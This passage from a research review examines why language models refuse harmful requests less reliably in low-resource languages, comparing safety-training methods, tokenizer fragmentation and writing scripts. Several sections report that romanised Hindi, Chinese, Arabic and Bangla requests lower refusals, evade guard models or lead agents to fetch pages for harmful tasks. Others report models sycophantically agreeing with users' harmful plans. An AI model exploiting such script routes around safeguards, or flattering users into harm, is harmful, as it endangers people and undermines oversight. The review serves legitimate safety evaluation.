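These figures probably overstate the change in refusals. After *MPO* training, only 4.4 percent of Qwen's Swahili answers counted as safe in this second test, yet only 0.3 percent counted as harmful on MultiJail. The two tests use different requests and scoring methods, but a difference this large suggests that unusable answers count differently in each. If garbled Swahili counts as unsafe in the second test, some of the improvement may come from garbled answers becoming readable.

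The training also affected general ability somewhat. Qwen's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed at about 76 percent in English but fell from 55.2 to 52.7 percent across other languages, while Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6 percent. When Bu and colleagues applied the penalty in the middle of the network instead of at the last layer, general ability in other languages held up better, but safety improved less.

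A smaller gap between languages is not always an improvement. SDRRL, one of the older methods in the comparison, raised Qwen's share of safe answers in Swahili from 6.1 to 64.4 percent but lowered it in English from 93.3 to 57.2 percent.

Two further studies added safety data in many languages. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, researchers disabled models' existing refusal mechanism before training them on refusals in European languages, to see more clearly what that training added. According to *How I Aligned Your Model*, they found that training on English refusals alone carries over unevenly to other languages.

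*How I Aligned Your Model* expanded 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages, and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones built from the same template. Training on this data made models more resistant to harmful requests and reduced false refusals. But when safety experts who speak the languages checked a sample, they agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels and only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones, so some apparent false refusals may be reasonable.

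### Do the newer results overturn the 2024 conclusion?

These results contradict the strong version of this explanation, that safety training can do little for low-resource languages. The consistency method used about 1.2 million more tokens than training on English comparisons alone, far too few to teach a model Swahili. Yet on MultiJail, the share of Qwen's Swahili answers that were harmful fell from 30.8 to 0.6 percent. The model must already have had enough ability in Swahili for the training to build on.

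It is less clear what that knowledge was. Qwen may have learned to recognise harm in Swahili as it does in English, or it may have learned to refuse almost anything in Swahili that looks unusual. Either would produce the same score on harmful prompts. False refusal rates would distinguish the two, but Bu and colleagues' main results don't include any, and a multiple-choice knowledge test is a poor substitute.

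A weaker version of the 2024 conclusion still stands: the weaker a model is in a language, the less ordinary safety training helps in that language. When Qwen was trained on English comparisons alone, its share of safe answers rose by 17 points in Bengali and Urdu but by only 1 point in Swahili and 5 in Kurdish. The newer version of Apertus 8B shows a similar pattern, with little gain in Hausa or Yoruba. No one has shown that the consistency method works in a language almost absent from pretraining, such as Igala.

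The models have changed as well as the methods. Llama 2 gave mostly irrelevant answers in Shen and colleagues' experiment, while 94 percent of Gemma 2's answers in Swahili were safe before Bu and colleagues trained it. Translated example answers might therefore work better today than they did in 2024, even without the consistency goal.

Lucas and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of safety training by comparing dialects of English, which avoids translation problems and differences in script. They tested 20 guard models on 50 dialects. Before training on dialect examples, the models judged 82.8 percent of texts correctly in standard American English and 67.1 percent on average in the dialects. After it, accuracy reached 97.4 percent and the average gap shrank to 0.2 points or less. For six dialects, however, a difference of about 6 points remained in how often the models missed harmful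 texts. Lucas and colleagues see this as evidence that later training cannot make up for pretraining. But the training removed almost the entire average gap, which supports the safety-training explanation at least as well. The same training would probably achieve less in Hausa, which has far less in common with standard English than any dialect does.

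## Does the tokenizer explain it?

Fragmentation may well widen the safety gap, but no one has isolated its effect, and it can't be the whole cause. GPT-4.1 fetched web pages for 88 percent of harmful requests in both Igbo and Amharic, although its tokenizer needs almost four times as many tokens for Amharic as for the same text in Igbo. The main evidence that the tokenizer matters comes from a large study of six models, but that study's score depends on fragmentation.

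### How could fragmentation weaken a refusal?

GPT-5's tokenizer splits the average Amharic word into about nine tokens. Most of these mean little on their own, so the model has to build the word's meaning from the sequence. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose that a model does this badly when it has seen too few such sequences. In their account, the resulting internal activity is too vague to trigger the refusal the model learned in English, and they expect the model to fall back on agreeing with the user.

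Indirect evidence suggests that fragmentation weakens understanding. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rust and colleagues (2021) found the tokenizer matters as much for performance in a language as the amount of pretraining text. But according to work by Schmidt and colleagues, cited in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), fewer tokens alone do not make a better model.

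The way text is split into tokens can also affect whether a model refuses. Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geh and colleagues in which text split in unusual ways kept its meaning but could get past safety training and guard models. Those splits were unfamiliar to the models, however, whereas the tokenizer splits ordinary Amharic text the same way in training and in use.

If fragmentation drives the gap, a model should be less safe in the languages its tokenizer fragments most, and a better tokenizer should narrow the gap even if nothing else changes. Most studies only compare existing languages and models, so a shortage of training text could produce the same pattern.

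### Which languages do tokenizers fragment most?

The table gives token premiums relative to English from Câmara for four tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.13 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 5.15 | 2.97 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 5.32 | 2.09 | 1.69 |
| Igbo | 2.70 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 1.75 |
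| Somali | 2.45 | 2.44 | 2.48 | 1.82 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 4.24 | 4.49 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 3.83 | 7.69 | 6.76 |

These tokenizers date from 2023 and 2024, but some newer models still use them. Arimbur and colleagues report that GPT-5 has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and that DeepSeek-V4 uses the same vocabulary as DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measured a recent Claude tokenizer through Anthropic's token-counting service, but only for French and Chinese.

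OpenAI's newer tokenizer cut the premiums of Hindi and Bengali by more than 70 percent, but those of Swahili, Igbo, Somali, Hausa and Yoruba by only 25 to 35 percent. Differences among India's languages can be just as large. With the same tokenizer, Arimbur and colleagues measured a premium of 1.57 for Hindi, 5.01 for Odia and 13.72 for Santali, which has its own script.

### The case for the tokenizer: sycophancy in 38 languages

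Shah and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics. Four were safety-critical, such as illegal activities and drug use, and others were controversial or neutral. In one prompt, the user announces a plan to evade taxes and invites the model to agree that taxation is theft.

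For each prompt, the researchers prepared one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, then calculated which had the higher probability under the model. The models did not write answers of their own. With 150 prompts per topic and language, the test produced 1.1 million forced choices. The sycophancy rate is the share in which the agreeing answer was more probable.

The 38 languages fall into three tiers. The researchers call the lowest tier *zero-shot*. It consists of Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia, which are almost absent from the data that teaches models to follow instructions.

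| Model | High-resource, 19 languages (%) | Low-resource, 14 languages (%) | Zero-shot, 5 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

All six models were most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. In the general-purpose models, such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy also rose with fertility, although the paper shows the correlations only in charts.

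Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI, are the exceptions, since they were not much more sycophantic in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the models' tokenizers, which both developers built to handle Indian scripts efficiently. Because both models were more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages, where fertility is high, the researchers call the pattern "causal evidence" that safety depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

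The results by topic fit this mechanism poorly. If fragmentation worked by blocking refusals, the gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages should be clearly wider on safety-critical topics than on neutral ones, because a model doesn't need a learned refusal to disagree with someone about an all-meat diet. The gap was somewhat wider in Sarvam-M (40.9 points against 34.6), but in the other five models the gaps on the two kinds of topic were within 4 points of each other.

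### Does the score itself depend on the tokenizer?

A longer answer is almost always less probable than a shorter one, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. To correct for this, Shah and colleagues averaged over tokens:

score = (log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)) ÷ N

The score is negative, and the answer with the score closer to zero wins. But N depends on the tokenizer. In the invented example below, switching from tokenizer A to tokenizer B changes only the number of tokens, not the probability of each whole answer.

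| | Agreeing answer | Refusing answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the whole answer | −30 | −24 | refusing |
| Tokens with tokenizer A | 20 | 20 | |
| Score with tokenizer A | −1.50 | −1.20 | refusing |
| Tokens with tokenizer B | 60 | 40 | |
| Score with tokenizer B | −0.50 | −0.60 | agreeing |
| Length in bytes | 300 | 300 | |
| Log-probability per byte | −0.10 | −0.08 | refusing |

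The model is e^6, or about 400, times as likely to write the refusing answer, whichever tokenizer it uses. But with tokenizer B, the study would count the model as sycophantic, because B splits the agreeing answer into more pieces. If B had tripled the length of both answers, both scores would have shrunk by the same factor and the refusing answer would still have scored higher. The score is misleading only when a tokenizer splits one answer more finely than the other, as it might if that answer contained more rare words.

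Scripts that the tokenizer splits into bytes are especially prone to this problem. Every Khmer letter takes three bytes, and the first is always the same, so a model can predict some of these tokens with near certainty. Such tokens pull the average towards zero and favour the answer that has more of them. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would remove the tokenizer's effect on N, but Shah and colleagues report only the score per token, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

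The researchers used a forced choice to avoid judging garbled text, but this method also doesn't distinguish sycophancy from an inability to tell the answers apart. A model that didn't understand a Khmer prompt would still have to prefer one answer, and if it chose at random, its sycophancy rate would be 50 percent. The rates in high-resource languages were between 20 and 37 percent, so incomprehension alone would tend to raise the rate in a language the model understands poorly.

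Random choice cannot explain every result. On safety-critical topics, several models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70 percent of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Either they preferred agreement itself, or they preferred some superficial feature common to the agreeing answers, such as their length or a typical opening.

The fertility figures for Khmer, Lao and Burmese are also doubtful. Shah and colleagues used spaces to count words, which inflates fertility in these languages because they do not put spaces between all words. The same error affects Thai, Chinese and Japanese in the high-resource tier, so its overall effect on the correlation is unclear.

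### Whose tokenizer does Sarvam-M use?

The causal argument wrongly assumes that Sarvam-M has a tokenizer made for Indian languages. Arimbur and colleagues ran its tokenizer on 25 combinations of Indian language and script and got exactly the same token counts as with Mistral-Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) also identifies it as Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, with 131,072 entries. Sarvam AI took this tokenizer from Mistral but built its own for other models.

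Part of the argument still holds, because Tekken handles most Indian languages fairly well. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages in the sycophancy study are languages of India. The median premium for these eleven, based on counts by Arimbur and colleagues, is 2.2 with Tekken and 6.1 with Qwen2.5's tokenizer. Sarvam-M was also much less sycophantic than Qwen2.5 in the low-resource tier, at 19.5 percent compared with 42.5 percent.

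But the two models also differ in size and training, and Sarvam AI adapted its model to Indian languages. Elsewhere in the paper, Shah and colleagues attribute the exception to training data coverage. Their results can't show whether training data coverage or the tokenizer is responsible.

Comparing Sarvam-M with a Mistral chat model that also uses the Tekken tokenizer would help. If Sarvam-M were less sycophantic in Hindi than that model, the tokenizer could not explain the difference. The study's Mistral model, Mistral 7B, can't be used for this comparison because it has an older tokenizer, with a Hindi premium of about 5.5.

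Odia could also help to separate the explanations. Tekken fragments it severely, with a premium of 12.93 compared with 1.79 for Hindi. If Sarvam AI trained the model on plenty of Odia and the model was still highly sycophantic in Odia, the tokenizer would be a likelier cause. But the paper's tables give only the average for the five zero-shot languages. Arimbur and colleagues did not measure Gemma 3, so their counts can't be used to test the claim about its tokenizer.

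### Somali: similar fragmentation, different refusal rates

Comparing several models in one language avoids some of these problems, since the requests stay the same. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. Dahir, a native speaker, checked the translations. A Claude model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear ones, such as those that were off-topic or in the wrong language.

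| Model | Tokens per Somali word | Refused: English (%) | Refused: Somali (%) | Harmful: Somali (%) | Unclear: Somali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.20 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Aya 23 8B | 2.34 | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.49 | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.51 | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Gemma has the lowest fertility and refuses most often, as the hypothesis predicts, but Aya has the second-lowest fertility and refuses least. Llama and Qwen split Somali text into almost the same number of tokens, yet Qwen refuses more than three times as often as Llama.

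Aya is not a clean counterexample, because 91 of its 100 Somali answers were unclear. Somali is not among the 23 languages its developers list as supported. Aya helped with only one of 50 harmless Somali requests and refused 17. Its low refusal rate on harmful requests therefore mostly reflects poor Somali rather than willingness to help. Its results do suggest that moderate fragmentation helps little if a model has barely learned the language.

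The other models also did poorly on the harmless requests. Gemma's answers were on topic 62 percent of the time, Llama's 6 percent and Qwen's never. When their answers to harmful requests were clear enough to classify, Gemma and Qwen both refused about 86 percent of the time, although Gemma has the lowest fertility of the four models and Qwen the highest. Qwen's rate is based on only 29 answers.

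Four models are too few to settle the question, particularly when their fertility differs by only 14 percent. A small effect of fragmentation would be hidden by the much larger differences in their Somali proficiency. Dahir also ran Aya at full 16-bit precision and the others in compressed form, and the compression may have affected their Somali more than their English.

### What seven languages can and cannot show

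Nawal and colleagues tested whether text encoding affects how often AI agents fetch web pages for harmful requests. Across seven languages, the correlation between average bytes per character and fetch rate was −0.16 (p = 0.74). Igbo averages 1.14 bytes per character, close to English, but its fetch rate was 27.5 points higher.

This is weak evidence against the tokenizer explanation, because bytes per character measure how a computer stores text, not how a tokenizer splits it. Nawal and colleagues describe Igbo as having "English-like fertility", but Câmara found that it needs 1.75 to 3.24 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Hindi characters take about three times as many bytes as English letters, yet with GPT-5's tokenizer, Hindi needs fewer tokens relative to English than Igbo does.

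Seven languages are also too few to rule out a strong relationship. A standard approximation for the 95 percent range of a correlation r from n languages is

arctanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), converted back with tanh

For r = −0.16 and n = 7, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.81 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction.

For a more direct comparison, the table pairs Câmara's token premiums with fetch rates from Nawal and colleagues for two models that use the tokenizers he measured. The Amharic rates come from an extra test that the researchers left out of their averages.

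| Language | GPT-4.1: premium | GPT-4.1: harmful requests with a fetch (%) | Qwen2.5 14B: premium | Qwen2.5 14B: harmful requests with a fetch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 46.3 | 1.00 | 40.2 |
| Chinese | 1.13 | 64.2 | 0.90 | 46.6 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 70.3 | 1.98 | 68.9 |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 64.9 | 5.15 | 68.2 |
| Igbo | 1.75 | 88.5 | 2.60 | 78.0 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 88.2 | 3.83 | 73.6 |

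GPT-4.1 tended to fetch pages more often in the more fragmented languages, but its fetch rate was no higher in Amharic (premium 6.76) than in Igbo (premium 1.75). From Hindi to Igbo, the fetch rate rose by almost 24 points, although the premium hardly changed.

Qwen2.5 14B fits the hypothesis less well. Its tokenizer fragments Hindi twice as much as Igbo, yet the model fetched pages less often in Hindi. The amount of text in each language may hide an effect of fragmentation. The web collection mC4 has 24 billion tokens of Hindi, 1 billion of Swahili and 0.09 billion of Igbo, so a model may have had enough Hindi text to learn the language despite the fragmentation. The premiums also come from a formal legal text and may differ for the requests.

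*IndicSafe* (2026), a study of safety in South Asian languages, rules out script coverage as a cause because two tokenizers produced no unknown tokens in any of its 12 languages. But these tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chat models in the study. Also, a tokenizer that can represent every character of a language can still split its words into many pieces.

### Changing only the tokenizer

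To isolate the effect of fragmentation, researchers need models that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 such models, though not to study safety. The models have about a billion parameters each and share the same architecture, starting values and mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian training text, but each uses a different existing tokenizer.

The researchers asked the models simple questions, such as the capital of France. They then repeated the questions with typing errors, missing accents and other changes that alter the tokens but not the meaning, and measured how much accuracy fell:

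relative drop = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version) ÷ accuracy on the original

Answers were scored by length in bytes, which avoids the problem with scoring per token. The smallest average drop, 17 percent, came with TokenMonster, a tokenizer whose 32,000 entries come only from English text, although that model also did worse on the original questions. The drop was 22 percent with ByT5, which turns every byte into a token, and 24 percent with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The largest drop, 27 percent, came with Tekken. Neither fertility nor token premiums explained the differences.

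ByT5 splits every word as far as possible, so heavy fragmentation evidently doesn't always make a model fragile. Fragmentation may do more harm in a low-resource language, where the model has seen too little text to learn how the pieces combine. This experiment can't test that, because each of the five languages had at least 15 billion tokens. The models also had no safety training, and nobody tested whether they refuse harmful requests.

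Each model received 100 billion tokens, which amount to about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and 471 with Gemma 2's. A model whose tokenizer splits text into more tokens therefore learns from less text. When the researchers gave four of the models equal amounts of text, the differences in how well they coped with altered questions remained.

Another approach is to add new tokens to an existing model. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) did this to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. They added about 10,000 tokens for each language and continued pretraining on up to 250,000 documents. They also trained copies on the same documents without adding tokens, which gives close to the comparison needed to test the tokenizer hypothesis. But their safety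 tests cover false beliefs and hateful language rather than refusals of harmful requests.

The full experiment looks feasible. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers enlarged a trained model's tokenizer and then ran the usual later training unchanged. A developer could therefore give identical safety training to two versions of a model, one with the original tokenizer and one with the enlarged tokenizer.

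Researchers could test the tokenizer's effect in Amharic by continuing to pretrain two copies of one model on the same Amharic text, adding Amharic tokens to only one copy's tokenizer. After giving both copies identical safety training, they would send them harmful and harmless requests and count refusals, harmful answers and replies that show the model didn't understand. If the copy with the new tokens refused more harmful requests but no more harmless ones, fragmentation would be part of the cause. If it only understood more requests and answered the harmful ones, the better tokenizer would have made the model more capable in Amharic without making it safer. The continued pretraining would have to be long enough for the model to learn the new tokens, or the experiment would underestimate their benefit.

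## Does the writing system matter?

A non-Latin script alone does not seem to weaken a model's safety protections. Models refuse most harmful requests in Russian, Chinese and Arabic script. They refuse far fewer when the same Arabic or Hindi requests are written in Latin letters, probably because they were trained on less text in that form and often fail to understand it.

Script is easier to test than the other explanations because researchers can write the same Hindi sentence in Devanagari or in Latin letters without changing its words or meaning. They can't change a language's grammar while keeping everything else the same. Script is harder to isolate in comparisons between languages. When Shah and colleagues included script in a regression on sycophancy, they also had to allow for resource tier and language family, which overlap with it. Romanised text is also common, since many speakers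 of Arabic, Hindi and Bangla ordinarily type in Latin letters.

If an unfamiliar script makes a request less similar to the English ones that a model learned to refuse, then romanising the request (writing it in Latin letters) should raise the refusal rate.

### Script matters less than the amount of text

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each. They sorted the languages into tiers by each language's share of Common Crawl. The table regroups their results by script and averages the three models. It leaves out English and the middle tier, which has no languages written in Latin script.

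| Languages | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource, Latin script (German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish) | 89.2 | 1.0 |
| High-resource, other scripts (Russian, Chinese, Japanese) | 83.4 | 1.2 |
| Low-resource, Latin script (Swahili, Yoruba) | 46.4 | 15.1 |
| Low-resource, other scripts (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala) | 42.6 | 7.2 |

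The refusal rate differed by more than 40 percentage points between resource tiers, but by only 4 to 6 points between scripts within a tier. Much of the difference between scripts in the high-resource tier comes from Llama, which refused only 57 percent of the harmful requests in Japanese. The average refusal rate was 89 percent for Russian, the same as for the languages written in the Latin alphabet, and 85 percent for Chinese.

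In the low-resource tier, even the small advantage of Latin letters is doubtful. The models refused 27 percent of the harmless requests in Yoruba, so some of their refusals in that language had little to do with harm. If we subtract false refusals, the languages with other scripts score slightly higher, with 35 points compared with 31. Six languages are too few to establish a small difference in either direction.

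### Romanisation makes commercial agents less cautious

Nawal and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring how often agents fetch a web page that helps with a harmful request. They converted the Hindi requests to Latin letters with ITRANS, a fixed scheme for transliterating Devanagari, and the Chinese requests with Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Mandarin. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each commercial model fetched the page.

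| Model | English (%) | Hindi: Devanagari (%) | Hindi: Latin letters (%) | Chinese: characters (%) | Chinese: Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 67.2 | 23.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 39.9 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 76.3 | 44.1 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 64.9 | 88.5 | 64.2 | 91.5 |
| Average | 39.1 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 43.9 | 74.4 |

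In their usual scripts, Hindi and Chinese were within 5 points of English on average. In Latin letters, they were 31 and 35 points above it, which is the opposite of what the script explanation predicts.

However, these romanisations are unusual. Few people type Hindi in ITRANS, and whole requests in Pinyin are ambiguous because many Chinese characters share a syllable. The comparison also covers only harmful requests, so it can't rule out that the models became more willing to fetch any page when they had trouble reading the request.

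*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found lower compliance with romanised prompts in South Asian languages, but it required answers in a fixed format and counted malformed ones as abstentions.

### Most lost refusals become off-topic text

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to see what they do when they no longer refuse. Each model received the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms. The Latin-script Arabic imitated the informal spelling people use online, and the Latin-script Hindi used the ITRANS transliteration scheme. For comparison, one form was English with digits in place of some letters, which changed the writing but not the language.

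Another language model sorted the 12,000 answers. An answer counts as on topic if it addresses the request without refusing, whether or not it is harmful.

| Written form | Refusal (%) | On topic (%) | Off topic (%) | Unusable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4 | 5.0 | 64.2 | 5.5 |
| Hindi in Devanagari | 92.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
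| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8 | 8.7 | 57.5 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary English | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| English with digits | 47.8 | 0.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

Romanisation reduced refusals in Arabic by 68 points, but on-topic answers did not become more common. The models mostly wrote about something else. If Bin Safi had counted every non-refusal as a safety failure, the failure rate in romanised Arabic would have been 75 percent.

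A second judge looked for specific, usable harmful content and found it in 116 of the 12,000 answers, or about 1 percent. Of these, 66 answered requests in ordinary writing and 50 answered the rewritten versions. The 96-token limit on answers could have cut off some harmful detail, but a smaller test with a 256-token limit gave a similar rate of 1.5 percent.

The labels are less certain for romanised text. When two automated judges assessed whether an answer addressed the request, they agreed in 95 percent of cases for Arabic script and 77 percent for romanised Arabic. This added uncertainty is too small to explain a fall of 68 points.

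### Could the models understand the romanised requests?

Bin Safi tested understanding without letting the models reply, so they could not refuse. The test gave each model a romanised request and four similar requests in English, one of which had the same meaning. Bin Safi then used the model's probabilities to determine which option it favoured. The correct option appeared in all four positions in turn, because small models are often biased towards a particular answer letter.

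A model that guesses would be right 25 percent of the time. If we assume that a model either recognises a request or guesses at random, we can estimate how many it recognised:

share recognised = (share correct − 25%) ÷ 75%

The table shows the corrected results for the five models tested. An answer addresses a request if it is a refusal or on topic.

| Model | Arabic: correct (%) | Arabic: recognised, estimate (%) | Arabic: addressed (%) | Hindi: correct (%) | Hindi: recognised, estimate (%) | Hindi: addressed (%) |
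|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 61.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 | 68.5 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 | 75.5 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 | 70.5 | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 | 47.0 | 29 | 32 |

When the requests were in Arabic script or Devanagari, the same models chose correctly 91 to 99 percent of the time, so romanisation made the requests much harder to understand. But the three Qwen models still recognised far more requests than they addressed. Bin Safi reports that recognition exceeded engagement in all ten combinations of model and language. That is true of the uncorrected scores, but after the correction the difference is small for Gemma and disappears for Llama in Hindi.

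Choosing among four meanings is also easier than working out a meaning from scratch, because recognising one word may be enough to choose correctly. A separate test avoided this problem by asking models to convert romanised Hindi back into Devanagari. Five of six models succeeded on more than 97 percent of requests, but a conversion needed a character similarity to the correct text of only 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as a success.

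Models usually did not refuse the requests they recognised. In a version of the multiple-choice test with the options in the original script, they refused 18 percent of the requests they had identified reliably and 8 percent of the others.

In a further experiment, five models first converted each request into its usual script and then answered the converted text. The average refusal rate rose from 33 to 67 percent for Hindi but only from 22 to 24 percent for Arabic, compared with 93 percent for the original script in both languages. The models converted the informal Arabic spelling much less accurately than the ITRANS Hindi, and sometimes turned a harmful word into a harmless one.

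These results are evidence against the claim that safety training is tied to a script. If it were, the models should have understood the romanised requests and helped with them, which they rarely did. Bin Safi also rejects the view that the models simply cannot understand such text, because they can recover some of its meaning when asked. The models seem to understand romanised requests less well and, when they answer normally, to use only part of what they do understand.

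### What this means for people who type in Latin letters

When people ask about pregnancy or a newborn baby, an off-topic answer can itself be a safety problem. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages on these topics that people had sent to a charity in India. In their sample, 702 of the 860 Hindi messages and 383 of the 523 Telugu messages were in Latin letters.

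Eight models sorted 3,153 messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with insufficient information. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines how many of the messages in a category a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. GPT-4o scored 78.5 on messages in Indian scripts and 75.9 on romanised ones. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-80B fell further, from 78.2 to 70.5. The largest drop for any model and language was 24 points.

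The errors are more informative than the overall score. The table gives the average for the four best models.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script (%) | Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8 | 7.4 |
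| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8 | 25.2 |

The models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts, and they misclassified fewer romanised emergencies as routine questions. The main change was that they classified more romanised emergencies as having insufficient information. For a woman with an emergency, this could mean a delay while the service asks for details, rather than false reassurance.

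People who type in Latin letters might also describe different problems or give less detail. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 medical prompts into both written forms of each language. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanised versions. Converting the real romanised messages into their native scripts raised GPT-4o's score to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's to 78.0.

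Misunderstanding explains only part of this difference. On prompts that a judge considered Qwen3-32B to have understood in both scripts, the model still scored 74.8 in the native script and 70.9 in Latin letters. Most of its errors on romanised Hindi prompts came after it had apparently understood them, while most of those in Telugu and Kannada came from misunderstanding.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the charity. They assume that all 41 million people the charity has reached would use such a system, and they treat the drop in score as an error rate.

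### Bangla: weaker filters, but not always more harm

Changing the script can also let harmful requests past a filter. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, prepared 2,049 prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters. They asked six language models to rate each prompt as safe, offensive, harmful or severe. In a separate test, they had the models answer the unsafe prompts and measured how often the models complied with those labelled harmful or severe.

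| Model | Unsafe prompts rated safe (%): Bangla script | Unsafe prompts rated safe (%): Latin letters | Complied with harmful prompts (%): Bangla script | Complied with harmful prompts (%): Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 87.8 | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 53.0 |
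| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
| TigerLLM | 47.6 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 21.9 |
| Average | 47.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 |

On average, the models rated many more unsafe prompts as safe when the prompts were in Latin letters instead of Bangla script, but they did not comply more often. Compliance rose by 3 to 9 points in four models but fell sharply in Command A+ and in TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, probably because those two did not understand the prompts. In Latin letters, they responded appropriately to only 25 and 33 percent of the prompts that were merely offensive, compared with 71 and 76 percent in Bangla script.

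Some dedicated guard models missed more unsafe prompts when the Bangla was written in Latin letters. PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 32.7 percent in Bangla script to 60.4 percent in Latin letters, and IndicGuard's rose similarly. Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the prompts in both scripts, though slightly fewer in Latin letters.

A program produced the romanised prompts and nobody checked them by hand, so they may differ from what Bangla speakers type. The labels come from the categories of the original datasets rather than a new review of each prompt.

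### What remains for the script itself?

Romanising a prompt changes its tokens as well as its script, and the model's training data may contain far less of the language in romanised form. A fall in refusals after romanisation therefore can't show that the script itself is responsible.

*One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) came closer to separating these causes by training small models from scratch on the same documents, either in the original script or in Latin letters. Each version had its own new tokenizer, so each model could learn its script equally well. Across five language tasks, Arabic averaged 80.3 in its own script and 80.7 in Latin letters, Hindi 81.0 and 80.7, and Russian 81.8 and 81.6. Chinese fell from 78.4 to between 74.1 and 76.3, depending on the romanisation, because different characters can have the same Latin spelling.

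Which of these alphabetic scripts was used made almost no difference once the models had equal training. The tasks included sorting texts by topic and finding names, but not refusing requests, so the study shows only that script need not impair understanding.

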